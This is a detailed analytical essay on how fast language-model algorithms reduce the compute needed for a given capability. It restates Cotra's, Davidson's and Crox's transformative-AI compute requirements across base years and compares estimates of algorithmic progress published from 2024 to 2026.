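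"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" also checked which models had seen the benchmarks during training. About 85% had trained on a benchmark's training set but not its test set, and about 2% on neither. The rest had trained on the test set as well, which would inflate their scores. Refitting the equation to the 85% gave a halving time of 5.7 months, so inflated scores do not seem to explain the fast progress.

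Newer models read more text before predicting each token, which lowers perplexity. A rough calculation by Ho and colleagues puts this effect at 10% to 60% of the yearly reduction in loss that they attribute to algorithms. If a forecaster subtracted all of it, an eight-month halving time would lengthen to between 9 and 20 months, and the 2020-to-2025 factor would fall from 2.26 OOM to between 0.9 and 2.0 OOM. That would probably subtract too much, because better algorithms did much to make long contexts practical.

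### One rate across the arrival of the transformer

The eight-month halving time is an average over 11 years, and the transformer, the most important change in methods, arrived in the middle of that period. To measure its contribution, Ho and colleagues added a term to their equation that lowers the loss of transformers by a constant proportion. They estimated that the transformer was equivalent to 9.6 times more compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

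A developer in 2020 already had the transformer, so its arrival should not count toward a conversion that starts in 2020. Dividing the paper's extrapolated 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023 by the transformer's factor of 9.6 leaves a gain of about 2,300-fold, or a halving time of 9.7 months. The 2020-to-2025 factor would then be 1.9 orders of magnitude instead of 2.4, or about 3.5 times smaller.

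However, their own test for a change of pace gives no sign that progress slowed after the transformer arrived. They let the rate differ before and after the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, by a wide margin for 2017 and only slightly for the others. They don't treat this as strong evidence of a speed-up, because the test could easily miss a modest change and data from before 2017 are sparse.

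The Chinchilla result of 2022 is the best-known improvement between 2020 and 2022, but it accounts for only a small part of the conversion. In the March version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on model size. The NeurIPS version lowers the range to 1.25 to 1.6, which is at most 0.2 of the 0.9 OOM that an eight-month halving time implies over those two years. The rest would have to come from better data and many smaller changes. Ho and colleagues warn that their method cannot give reliable figures for short periods or single innovations.

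### Compute and algorithms as shares of the gain

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in perplexity between larger training runs and better methods. They used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed 60% to 95% of the gain to more compute and data, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share is smaller in more recent comparisons, falling from about 24% between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3 to about 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

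Algorithms explain only 5% to 40% of the gain, but they still improved quickly. Their share is small because training runs grew even faster, doubling about every six months, with especially steep growth around 2018 and 2019. Base-year conversions use effective compute, and algorithms account for a little over a third of its growth since 2014, measured in OOM. A forecaster who lengthened the halving time because of the 5% to 40% share would be confusing how much methods improved with how much developers spent.

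### Carrying the rate to 2025

The dataset ends in 2023, so it covers at most two of the three years between the 2022 and 2025 base years. It also covers only pre-training, the main training run. This gap matters more for a 2025 base year because frontier developers were by then putting much more effort into training models to reason after pre-training, and no published compute data are good enough to show how fast this stage has improved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates progress between 2023 and 2025 at 16× to 60× per year with post-training included.

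Ho and colleagues do not predict future rates. They note that progress could slow if researchers have already found the easy improvements, or speed up as investment grows. A forecaster can allow for this by using the eight-month halving time only through 2023, when the data end. From 2020 to 2023 that gives 1.35 OOM. Over the next two years, a halving time of 16 months would add 0.45 OOM and one of 4 months would add 1.81 OOM. The full 2020-to-2025 factor is then between 1.8 and 3.2 OOM, or roughly 64 to 1,400.

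## 2025: Old compute requirements restated with the faster rate

By 2025, forecasters could replace the slow rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues had estimated from language models. The faster rate makes an old compute requirement smaller in 2025 FLOP and makes it fall faster in every later year.

### One requirement restated at two rates

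Cotra's best-guess median compute requirement for transformative AI was about 1e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A 30-month halving time gives two halvings between 2020 and 2025, which reduces the requirement by a factor of 4, to 2.5e34 FLOP (10^34.4). An eight-month halving time gives 7.5 halvings, which reduces it by a factor of 181, to 5.5e32 FLOP (10^32.7).

To turn these figures into dates, suppose that the largest training run at the start of 2025 uses 5e26 FLOP, or 10^26.7. Suppose also that physical compute in the largest runs grows 4.6 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend, which closes 0.66 OOM of the gap each year. Better algorithms close another 0.12 OOM a year at the slow rate and 0.45 at the fast one. With h as the halving time in years, the wait is:

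years = (log10 requirement − log10 run) / (0.66 + 0.301 / h)

With a 30-month halving time, the gap is 7.70 OOM and closes at 0.78 OOM a year, so it takes 9.8 years to close. With an eight-month halving time, the gap is 6.04 OOM and closes at 1.11 OOM a year, so it takes 5.4 years. The table also gives the two mixed cases, which use one rate for the years before 2025 and the other for the years after.

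| Halving time, 2020 to 2025 | Halving time after 2025 | Requirement in 2025 FLOP | Wait from 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 30 months | 2.5e34 | 9.8 years | late 2034 |
| 8 months | 30 months | 5.5e32 | 7.7 years | late 2032 |
| 30 months | 8 months | 2.5e34 | 6.9 years | late 2031 |
| 8 months | 8 months | 5.5e32 | 5.4 years | mid-2030 |

The faster rate brings the date forward by 4.4 years, from about 2035 to about 2030. If the forecaster restates the old requirement before changing the rate after 2025, restating brings the date forward by 2.1 years. If the forecaster changes the later rate first, restating brings it forward by only 1.5 years, because each OOM already takes less time to cross. Averaged over the two orders, restating accounts for 1.8 years and the faster rate after 2025 for 2.6.

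The case where compute requirements halve every eight months before 2025 and every 30 months after deserves more attention than it usually gets, because Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and can't show what happens after 2025. A forecaster who accepts their measurement but expects the easy improvements to run out would arrive at a date around late 2032.

The March 2024 version of the study gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which puts the example's date between mid-2028 and mid-2032. The later NeurIPS version has a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. At 22 months the example gives 2034, close to the result from Cotra's and Davidson's rates. At two months the requirement would already be below 5e26 FLOP in 2025. No developer has produced transformative AI with a run of that size, so a requirement of 1e35 FLOP and a two-month halving time cannot both be right.

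### What happens if compute growth slows

The worked example assumes that compute growth doesn't slow, and both of its dates depend on very large training runs. If compute grows 4.6 times a year, the largest run reaches about 2e30 physical FLOP by mid-2030 and 1.6e33 by late 2034. John Crox, who reran Davidson's model in 2025, thought that energy might start to block further growth at around 1e29 FLOP, a shortage of training data at around 1e30, and communication delays inside data centres at around 1e31. The fast forecast, for mid-2030, passes the first two of these points. The slow forecast, for late 2034, passes all three, the last by a factor of more than 100.

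A slowdown therefore delays the slow forecast much more. If physical compute grew only 2.5-fold a year from 2030, the fast forecast would slip by about two months, while the slow one would move to 2037. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, the fast forecast would still fall in 2030, but the slow one would move to about 2043. The two halving times would then give forecasts 12 years apart.

These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when compute growth slows, which may be wrong. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the longest task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, the time horizon's growth rate would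 fall by less than half, so the result implies that algorithmic progress slows along with compute.

The paper's own estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5 times a year, comes from comparing small and large models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. At that rate, the compute requirement halves every 6.6 months and falls by 2.7 OOM from 2020 to 2025. If both compute and algorithms progressed at half their old pace from 2030, the slow forecast in the worked example would move to late 2039 and the fast one to late 2030. If the slowdown had started in 2025, even the fast forecast would move to late 2035.

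Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give another reason to expect this link. They study a scenario in which AI systems automate all AI research while the supply of compute stays fixed. Researchers have so far had ever more compute, and may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale. With fixed compute, that source of progress would run out. To allow for this, Davidson and Houlden multiply the returns to research by 9/16. The ratio comes from two estimates of how long compute requirements take to halve. OpenAI's estimate for image classifiers, which holds capability fixed, is 16 months, and Epoch AI's is nine.

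The direction of that adjustment is reasonable, but its size is doubtful because the two studies used different methods, which may explain much of the gap between 16 and nine months.

### The faster rate uses up Cotra's ceilings

Cotra limited the total algorithmic improvement under each hypothesis to between 2 and 5 OOM by 2100. At her halving times, a steady exponential decline takes 20 years or more to reach any of these ceilings. With an eight-month halving time, it reaches a 2 OOM ceiling in about 4.4 years.

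| Hypotheses | Ceiling | Reached at Cotra's rates | Reached at 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor, short-horizon neural network | 2 OOM | 2043, 2040 | mid-2024 |
| Genome anchor, medium-horizon neural network | 3 OOM | 2050, 2040 | mid-2026 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 4 OOM | 2046 | late 2028 |
| Evolution anchor | 5 OOM | 2053 | early 2031 |

An eight-month halving time implies 2.26 OOM of algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025. With Cotra's ceilings unchanged, her model allows only 2 OOM over the whole century for the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon network, so the conversion for those two has to stop at 2 OOM and no further progress can follow.

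The ceilings also remove much of the benefit of the faster rate. In the worked example, with a ceiling of 3 OOM, the 1e35 requirement stops falling at 1e32 in mid-2026. After that, only growth in physical compute closes the gap, and the date moves from mid-2030 to the start of 2033. That is less than two years earlier than the slow forecast, which never reaches the ceiling.

The conversion from 2020 to 2025 is smaller if progress tapers off as it nears the ceiling. A curve that starts at the eight-month halving time and gradually flattens gives 1.35 OOM over those five years for a 2 OOM ceiling and 1.82 OOM for a 5 OOM ceiling, compared with 2.26 OOM for the plain exponential. At Cotra's own rates, the two shapes differed by less than 0.1 OOM. At the eight-month rate, the difference is large enough that a forecaster who keeps a ceiling has to choose a shape even to restate a figure from five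 years earlier.

Evidence since 2020 suggests that Cotra's lowest ceilings on algorithmic progress were too low. Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOM in about three years, as much as Cotra allowed in total for the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon network. They also estimate that a human brain uses about 1e24 FLOP in 30 years of learning. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor was 1e28 FLOP, so with her 2 OOM ceiling the requirement is still 1e26 in 2100, 100 times their estimate for the brain.

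Davidson and Houlden's own estimate of the room for improvement, 6 to 16 OOM, should not replace her ceilings. They start with an AI system that can automate AI research and assume, in what they call "a very toy calculation", that training it takes 1e28 FLOP. That is 4 OOM more than a human lifetime of learning, and they widen this to a range of 2 to 6 OOM. They then add 4 to 10 OOM for ways learning could be more efficient than in the brain, such as better-chosen data, far more data per connection, and learning rules that biology cannot use. Their individual guesses for these gains add up to as much as 14 OOM, but they cap the range at 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

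Davidson and Houlden's 6-to-16 range is an estimate of how much more capable a system could become with fixed compute. Cotra's ceilings instead limit how far the compute needed for a fixed capability can fall, and Davidson and Houlden think this limit could be much closer. They point out that nobody could train AGI with the compute GPT-4 uses for a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token of output. A forecaster who adopts the faster rate therefore needs a separate ceiling on how far a fixed requirement can fall.

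### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Crox's update applies the newer rates to the interactive version of Davidson's full model, which includes research spending and automation. The model's original settings gave full automation of the economy in about 2040. Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's estimates and lowered its compute requirement for separate reasons.

The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Crox replaced this with about 12-fold a year, from roughly fourfold growth in physical compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. He described the new growth as about five times faster, which is the ratio of the two yearly multiples. In orders of magnitude, growth rises from 0.40 to 1.08 a year, so a developer closes a given gap about 2.7 times as fast.

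Davidson's model calculates software growth from research inputs, so Crox could not enter a threefold yearly gain directly. He kept the returns parameter at 1.25 and worked out that inputs would have to grow 2.4-fold a year to produce that gain, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. He therefore raised the yearly growth of both research labour and research compute from 18% to 140%.

This setting reproduces the measured rate, but it assumes that research inputs grow much faster than the roughly 20% a year Davidson had estimated. Crox argued that spending on research should rise roughly in step with spending on training runs, which was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even if inputs did grow that fast, they could not do so for long, because ten years of 2.4-fold annual growth would multiply them more than 6,000 times. The threefold annual gain would then have to slow unless AI systems took over much of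 the research, as they eventually do in Davidson's model.

The units may also be a problem. Davidson's report uses instantaneous growth rates. If the interactive version does too, a setting of 1.4 means that each year inputs grow by a factor of e^1.4, or about 4.1, and software improves by a factor of about 5.8 instead of 3. At the original setting of 18%, the two interpretations give nearly the same growth.

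Crox's results, for the year in which AI could automate the whole economy, were:

| Change to the model | Date |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms only | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The faster growth rates alone bring the date forward by about five years, and the lower requirement alone by about eight. Together they bring it forward by about eleven years rather than thirteen, because a lower requirement leaves fewer OOM for the faster growth to cover. Crox attributed about half of the total change to the growth rates. That is close to the most they can account for, since they contribute only three to four years if the lower requirement is applied first.

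Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3 times a year adds 0.36 of the 0.68 OOM increase in annual growth, and physical compute adds the rest. By this estimate, the faster algorithmic rate accounts for roughly two or three of the eleven years.

Late 2034 is also much later than the mid-2030 date in the worked example, which uses a similar rate of growth. Crox started from a requirement of 1e36 in 2022 FLOP. The worked example's requirement of 1e35 in 2020 FLOP converts to 1.3e34 in 2022 FLOP at an eight-month halving time, which is 1.9 OOM lower than Crox's. Davidson's model also caps the share of chips used for training at 10%, so physical compute grows more slowly once a developer reaches that limit.

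### Why the cut from 1e36 to 2e32 is not a conversion

Crox reduced the compute requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, a fall of 3.7 orders of magnitude. Both figures are in 2022 FLOP, so none of the fall represents algorithmic progress. Treating it as algorithmic progress from 2022 to 2025 would wrongly imply a halving time of about three months.

He based the new figure on the abilities of AI systems at the end of 2024. He estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 3e25 FLOP to train, based on its parameter and training token counts. He then multiplied by three for each year since 2022 and got about 5e26 in 2022 FLOP.

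This step converts the figure from a later base year to an earlier one by multiplying it by about 17. That factor represents 2.6 years of threefold annual progress, roughly the time from the start of 2022 to the model's release in July 2024. Counting two years from 2022 to 2024 would give a factor of 9 and a result of 2.7e26, so leaving the month unstated makes the result uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

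Crox made rougher estimates for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the price of access as a stand-in for model size, and arrived at about 1e27 in 2022 FLOP for the leading systems. He judged that they could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson's model puts 2 OOM of effective compute between 1% and 20% automation and 4 OOM between 20% and 100%. Logarithmic interpolation places a system at 2.5% about 5.4 OOM short of full automation, which would therefore require 2.4e32 in 2022 FLOP, matching Crox's rounded figure.

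The result depends heavily on the 2.5%, which Crox acknowledged is hard to support with evidence. If the same systems automated 1% of tasks, the requirement would be 1e33; if they automated 10%, it would be about 3e31. He supported his range of 1% to 10% with tests of AI systems on research engineering tasks and interviews with researchers, but neither directly measures a share of tasks.

Anchoring the requirement to current systems has an advantage over starting with the brain, because an error in the assumed rate before 2024 cancels out. If Crox had assumed a 30-month halving time, Llama 3.1 would have been estimated at about 6e25 in 2022 FLOP instead of 5e26, and the requirement for full automation would have fallen by the same factor. The distance between them would still be 5.4 OOM, so only progress after 2024 affects the date. A requirement from 2020 has to be adjusted for progress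 in the intervening years, so an error in the rate for those years does affect the date.

The error cancels only if the forecaster uses the same rate throughout. In the run that lowered only the requirement, Crox kept the model's original software growth of about 1.3 times a year. That rate gives a gain of about a factor of 2 from 2022 to mid-2024, but the requirement of 2e32 is based on a factor of 17, so it is about 0.9 OOM too high for that run. At growth of 2.5 times a year, the excess adds about two years, so a consistent run would probably have given a date closer to 2030 than to 2032.

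Crox followed the interactive version in treating the original 1e36 as 2022 FLOP, although Davidson derived it with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 1e36 in 2020 FLOP is 1.1e35 in 2022 FLOP. With that figure, the run that changes only the growth rate would give a date almost a year earlier than late 2034. The cut to 2e32 would shrink to 2.7 OOM, but the final result of late 2028 would not change, because Crox based 2e32 on current systems, not Davidson's number.

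Crox did not treat late 2028 as his forecast. He also drew up three scenarios outside the interactive model, two of which had growth in compute and algorithmic progress slowing after 2025. Full automation came in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one and around 2035 in the conservative one, and his overall mean was 2030. In the conservative scenario he set algorithmic progress at 1.5 times a year, a halving time of about 20 months, partly because critics had argued that Epoch AI's method overstates this progress.

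### How much of the error to blame on algorithms

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Crox's work in a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report. He concluded that Cotra had most of the structure right and that her date was about twenty years too late mainly because she assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress. He thought correcting that rate alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones.

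His old total for the growth of effective compute is 3.6 times a year and his new one is 10.7, compared with Crox's 2.5 and 12. The table splits each total into its parts.

| Growth per year | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time to grow 12 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's interactive settings (Crox) | 1.9× | 1.3× | 2.5× | 30 years |
| Cotra and Davidson (Alexander) | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 years |
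| Epoch AI's estimates (Alexander) | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 years |
| Epoch AI's estimates (Crox) | 4× | 3× | 12× | 11 years |

The algorithmic rates agree, so the totals differ only because of physical compute. The 2.5 comes from the interactive version's default settings, in which spending on training grows about 1.9 times a year and the price of compute barely falls. Alexander's 3.6 includes a separate factor for falling prices. Prices falling by a factor of about 1.4 a year would close the gap. The newer totals differ because Alexander multiplies threefold algorithmic progress by 3.6, while Crox multiplies it by 4, the low end of a range of 4 to 5. Alexander's comparison coincidentally uses 3.6 for both the old growth of effective compute and the new growth of physical compute.

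The share of the forecast error that comes from algorithms depends on the baseline. With Alexander's figures, correcting only the algorithmic rate shortens a 12 OOM climb from 22 years to 13, close to the 12 years with everything corrected. With the interactive settings, the same correction shortens it from 30 years to 16, and correcting only physical compute shortens it to 17. Alexander's claim fits the forecasts as he describes them but not the model Crox reran, in which the algorithmic and physical compute errors were about equally large.

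Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress also pose a problem for Alexander's claim. If a forecaster raises the rate to three times a year but still stops algorithmic progress at 3 OOM, physical compute has to supply the other 9 OOM, which takes about 20 years at 2.8 times a year. The correction then brings the forecast forward by little more than a year. To get Alexander's result, a forecaster has to raise or remove the ceilings as well as change the rate.

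Alexander also writes that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gives AGI in 2030. That date includes the cut in the requirement to 2e32. With Epoch AI's growth rates alone, Crox got late 2034. Alexander credits Cotra's anchors with holding up well, but Crox reached 2030 only by dropping a requirement based on them. On Crox's numbers, the brain-based requirement caused at least as much error as the growth rates.

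Alexander argues that the differences between Cotra's anchors matter little over a climb of twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs). This holds for the middle of her range, where the medium-horizon median of 3e34 is only half an OOM below the overall median of 1e35. Her short-horizon and long-horizon medians, however, are 7 OOMs apart, a gap that takes about 13 years to cross at the old growth rate and 7 at the new one. Faster growth makes disagreement about the requirement matter less, but seven years is still more than the forecast in the worked example moves when the halving time changes.

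### Forecasts that start from later algorithms

Some 2025 forecasts start from current or future systems instead of a 2020 requirement, but neither of the two most detailed ones gives a figure in 2025 FLOP. The closest is Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1e28 FLOP for a system that can automate AI research, which is in physical FLOP and has no stated base year. They note that it is a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade, and they adjust another parameter for progress up to 2030. The most natural reading is that 1e28 assumes the algorithms of about 2030.

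They start with training efficiency doubling every eight to nine months and shorten this to six months to include post-training. They then measure progress in "software", where one doubling helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. They count each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, so software doubles every three months. Only the six-month figure applies to training FLOP. Converting 2020 FLOP to 2025 FLOP with the three-month figure would give a factor of about a million, instead of the roughly 1,000 their assumptions imply.

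The table restates the requirements discussed here in the same base years. It shows the 1e28 figure two ways, as a requirement with 2025 algorithms and as a requirement with 2030 algorithms.

| Estimate | Halving time | 2020 FLOP | 2022 FLOP | 2025 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI | 8 months | 1e35 | 1.3e34 | 5.5e32 |
| Davidson, AGI | 8 months | 1e36 | 1.3e35 | 5.5e33 |
| Crox, full automation | 7.6 months | 1.8e33 | 2e32 | 7.4e30 |
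| Automated AI research, 2025 algorithms | 6 months | 1.0e31 | 6.4e29 | 1e28 |
| Automated AI research, 2030 algorithms | 6 months | 1.0e34 | 6.6e32 | 1.0e31 |

The two readings of 1e28 differ by a factor of about 1,000. If the figure assumes 2025 algorithms, a developer starting from a 5e26 run would reach it in about a year at the growth rates above, and Davidson and Houlden do not predict that. If it assumes 2030 algorithms, it is within a factor of 1.4 of Crox's figure when both are in 2025 FLOP. This agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because the capabilities differ, one figure comes from a toy calculation, and the conversion extends a six-month halving time to 2030. With an eight-month halving time, the 2030 reading gives 1.8e30 in 2025 FLOP, about a sixth as much as the six-month halving time gives.

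The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) states the requirement as a time horizon instead of a FLOP total. The forecasters extrapolate the time horizons that the organisation METR has measured for AI systems, and guess which horizon would correspond to an "automated coder" that can replace a developer's whole coding staff. They think this is better evidence about the requirement than a comparison with the brain. As with Crox's method, they don't have to convert an old figure, but they have to judge which horizon is long enough, and one of them says it is uncertain whether a month is.

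The model still uses effective compute to project how fast horizons grow. It puts the increase from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 10,000-fold, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year. If physical compute grew 4.6 times a year over that period, algorithms would account for the remaining order of magnitude or so a year, a halving time of less than four months. At that rate, algorithmic progress from 2022 to 2025 would amount to a factor of about 1,000, compared with 23 for an eight-month halving time. This split is rough because developers have published little about the compute behind their recent models. If physical compute grew more slowly, algorithms would account for more of the increase.

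The AI Futures Project does not assume that this pace continues. Its model's median date for a superhuman coder is about five years later than that of its predecessor from earlier in 2025. About two of those years come from a smaller effect of partial automation on research, partly because the earlier model overlooked diminishing returns and assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the growth of software efficiency forever. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds another year, as does counting the compute researchers need for experiments.

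The project also reports that, with newer data, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation and the economy, gives 2034. GATE sets its compute requirement with the same brain-based method as Davidson, so these dates do not independently support the requirement.

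## 2025–2026: Estimates ranging from two to sixty times a year

Forecasters in 2025 used an eight-month halving time that covered only pre-training and was based on models released up to 2023 and scored on old text collections. Estimates published since late 2025 use newer models and broader tests, and several include gains from post-training. Most imply faster progress. Their central values range from under 3 times a year to almost 60. Over the five years from 2020 to 2025, these rates compound to conversion factors of about 140 at the low end and about 600 million at the high end.

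Researchers get these estimates either by fitting lines through the models that needed the least compute at each capability level, or by statistically modeling how capability depends on compute and time.

### Lines through the cheapest models

To estimate how fast the compute requirement falls, a researcher picks a capability level and plots training compute against release date for the first model that reached it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of the line through those points is the yearly fall in the requirement. Hernandez and Brown did much the same in 2020 with image classifiers, most of which they trained themselves. The newer studies use models trained by others, so they need outside estimates of each model's training compute and a common measure of capability for old and new models.

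This method assumes very little about how capability grows with compute, but it does assume that the gap between two models on a line comes from the passage of time, not from differences between the laboratories that built them or errors in the compute estimates.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He used models released between March 2023 and September 2025, set a threshold every five points on the index, and fitted a line wherever at least two models had set records for reaching the threshold with the least compute. The twelve slopes range from 2.1 times a year to about 30,000 times, with a median of 16. His weighted mean, which gives more weight to thresholds with more record-setting models, is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57 times.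 He rounds this to 60, which means the compute needed to reach a given score halves about every two months.

Leaving out the 45-point threshold lowers the weighted mean from 57 times a year to about 25 but barely changes the median. The line for that threshold starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week.

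Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drove the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. Scher reran the analysis without either model and got a mean of 44 and the same median. Shah withdrew his claim about the two models, but he preferred the median and still thought the method unreliable because the slopes varied so widely. He agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress.

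Two things probably push the estimate up. Scher lacked compute figures or scores for GPT-4's weaker predecessors, so GPT-4, which scored 21.5 on the index, is the first model in his dataset to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20. The lines for the low thresholds therefore start from a much larger model than those thresholds required. The method also uses the lowest compute figure at each date, so it tends to keep figures that are wrongly low and drop those that are wrongly high. An early version of the analysis gave 200 times a year because of a couple of faulty compute entries.

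As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6e24 FLOP to train, and Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it 7.5 months later with about 7.8e23, a reduction of roughly 47 times a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Part of the compute saved in training is therefore spent each time someone uses the model, which training FLOP doesn't include.

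### A statistical model of capability and compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started by building a capability scale that covers models never tested on the same benchmarks. They treated each score as a function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and fitted all the capabilities and difficulties together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

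C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute with methods held fixed, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb / k).

They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute requirement fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

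The estimate is sensitive to k. A smaller k means compute explains less of the observed improvement, so Δb is larger, and the formula then divides Δb by the smaller k. LLaMA 2, with a k of 0.20, gives an estimate of 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives 20. With confidence intervals included, estimates for the three families span 1 to 50 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differed so much.

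They also tried several alternatives:

- Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gave 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.
- Adding distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, gave about 5.
- Estimating k from every model with a compute figure gave 2.7. This is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, and the fit credits some of the better methods to compute.
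- A single regression on compute and release date gave 20, with an interval of 7 to 40. Compute and methods improved together, so the regression cannot reliably separate them.
- Lines through the cheapest models, drawn in much the same way as Scher's, gave a median of 10, with individual lines from 2 to 400.

All of these except the lines assume that one number describes a model's capability. They also assume that k stays the same as methods improve, so a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the second assumption, arguing that past gains have favoured large training runs.

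Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker used a similar structure in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measuring capability by METR's time horizons. Epoch AI lists their estimate as 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40.

### The estimates as conversion factors

Anson Ho, who led the *Rosetta Stone* work, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He added that the guess might change "depending on the day". Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

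The table applies each rate to the full five years from 2020 to 2025. The last column converts the ends of each interval or range, where the source gives one.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | 2020 to 2025, OOM | Range, OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, k from all models | 2.7× | 2.2 (140×) | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2.4 (240×) | 1.5 to 8.0 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, distilled models included | 5× | 3.5 (3,100×) | – |
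| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main estimate | 6× | 3.9 (7,800×) | 0 to 8.5 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, highest-quality methods | 9× | 4.8 (59,000×) | 2.4 to 8.0 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, lines | 10× | 5.0 (100,000×) | 1.5 to 13.0 |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | 5.0 (100,000×) | 1.5 to 8.5 |
| MIRI, median line | 16× | 6.0 (1 million×) | – |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression | 20× | 6.5 (3.2 million×) | 4.2 to 8.0 |
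| MIRI, overall view | 20× | 6.5 (3.2 million×) | 1.5 to 11.5 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 57× | 8.8 (600 million×) | – |

Some of these conversions apply an estimate to years its data do not cover. Scher's models date from 2023 to 2025, and he does not claim that progress was as fast before then. A forecaster could use the eight-month halving time up to 2023 and Scher's rates only for the last two years. The 2020-to-2025 factor is then 3.8 OOM with his median and 4.9 with his weighted mean, close to the results for 6 and 10 times a year.

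Post-training gains may also have come in a few large steps instead of at a steady yearly rate. Ho's list includes an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly a factor of 10 in efficiency on science and mathematics benchmarks. Adding that gain once to five years of progress at 3 times a year gives 3.4 OOM, a factor of about 2,400. This total would be too high for tasks that don't benefit from long reasoning.

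### Checking the rates against particular models

Ho's comparison of GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3 can also test the other rates. Over the same six years, a gain of 10 times a year compounds to a million-fold, 3 times to about 730-fold, 6 times to 47,000-fold and 57 times to 34 billion-fold. Nobody has scaled up GPT-2's methods until they matched DeepSeek-V3, so the comparison can only test whether a rate is plausible. It is strong evidence against extending Scher's fastest rate back to 2019, and it makes even 10 times a year look high unless better data or greater scale supplied most of the gain.

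Measuring progress from GPT-2's level gives a much slower rate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 and better use of that hardware for another 2.5. Neither lowers the FLOP count, which leaves a factor of about 40 for algorithms and data. At that rate, the FLOP needed halves about every 16 months, or falls by 1.1 OOM from 2020 to 2025. The split is rough, and GPT-2's level is a very low target by 2025 standards.

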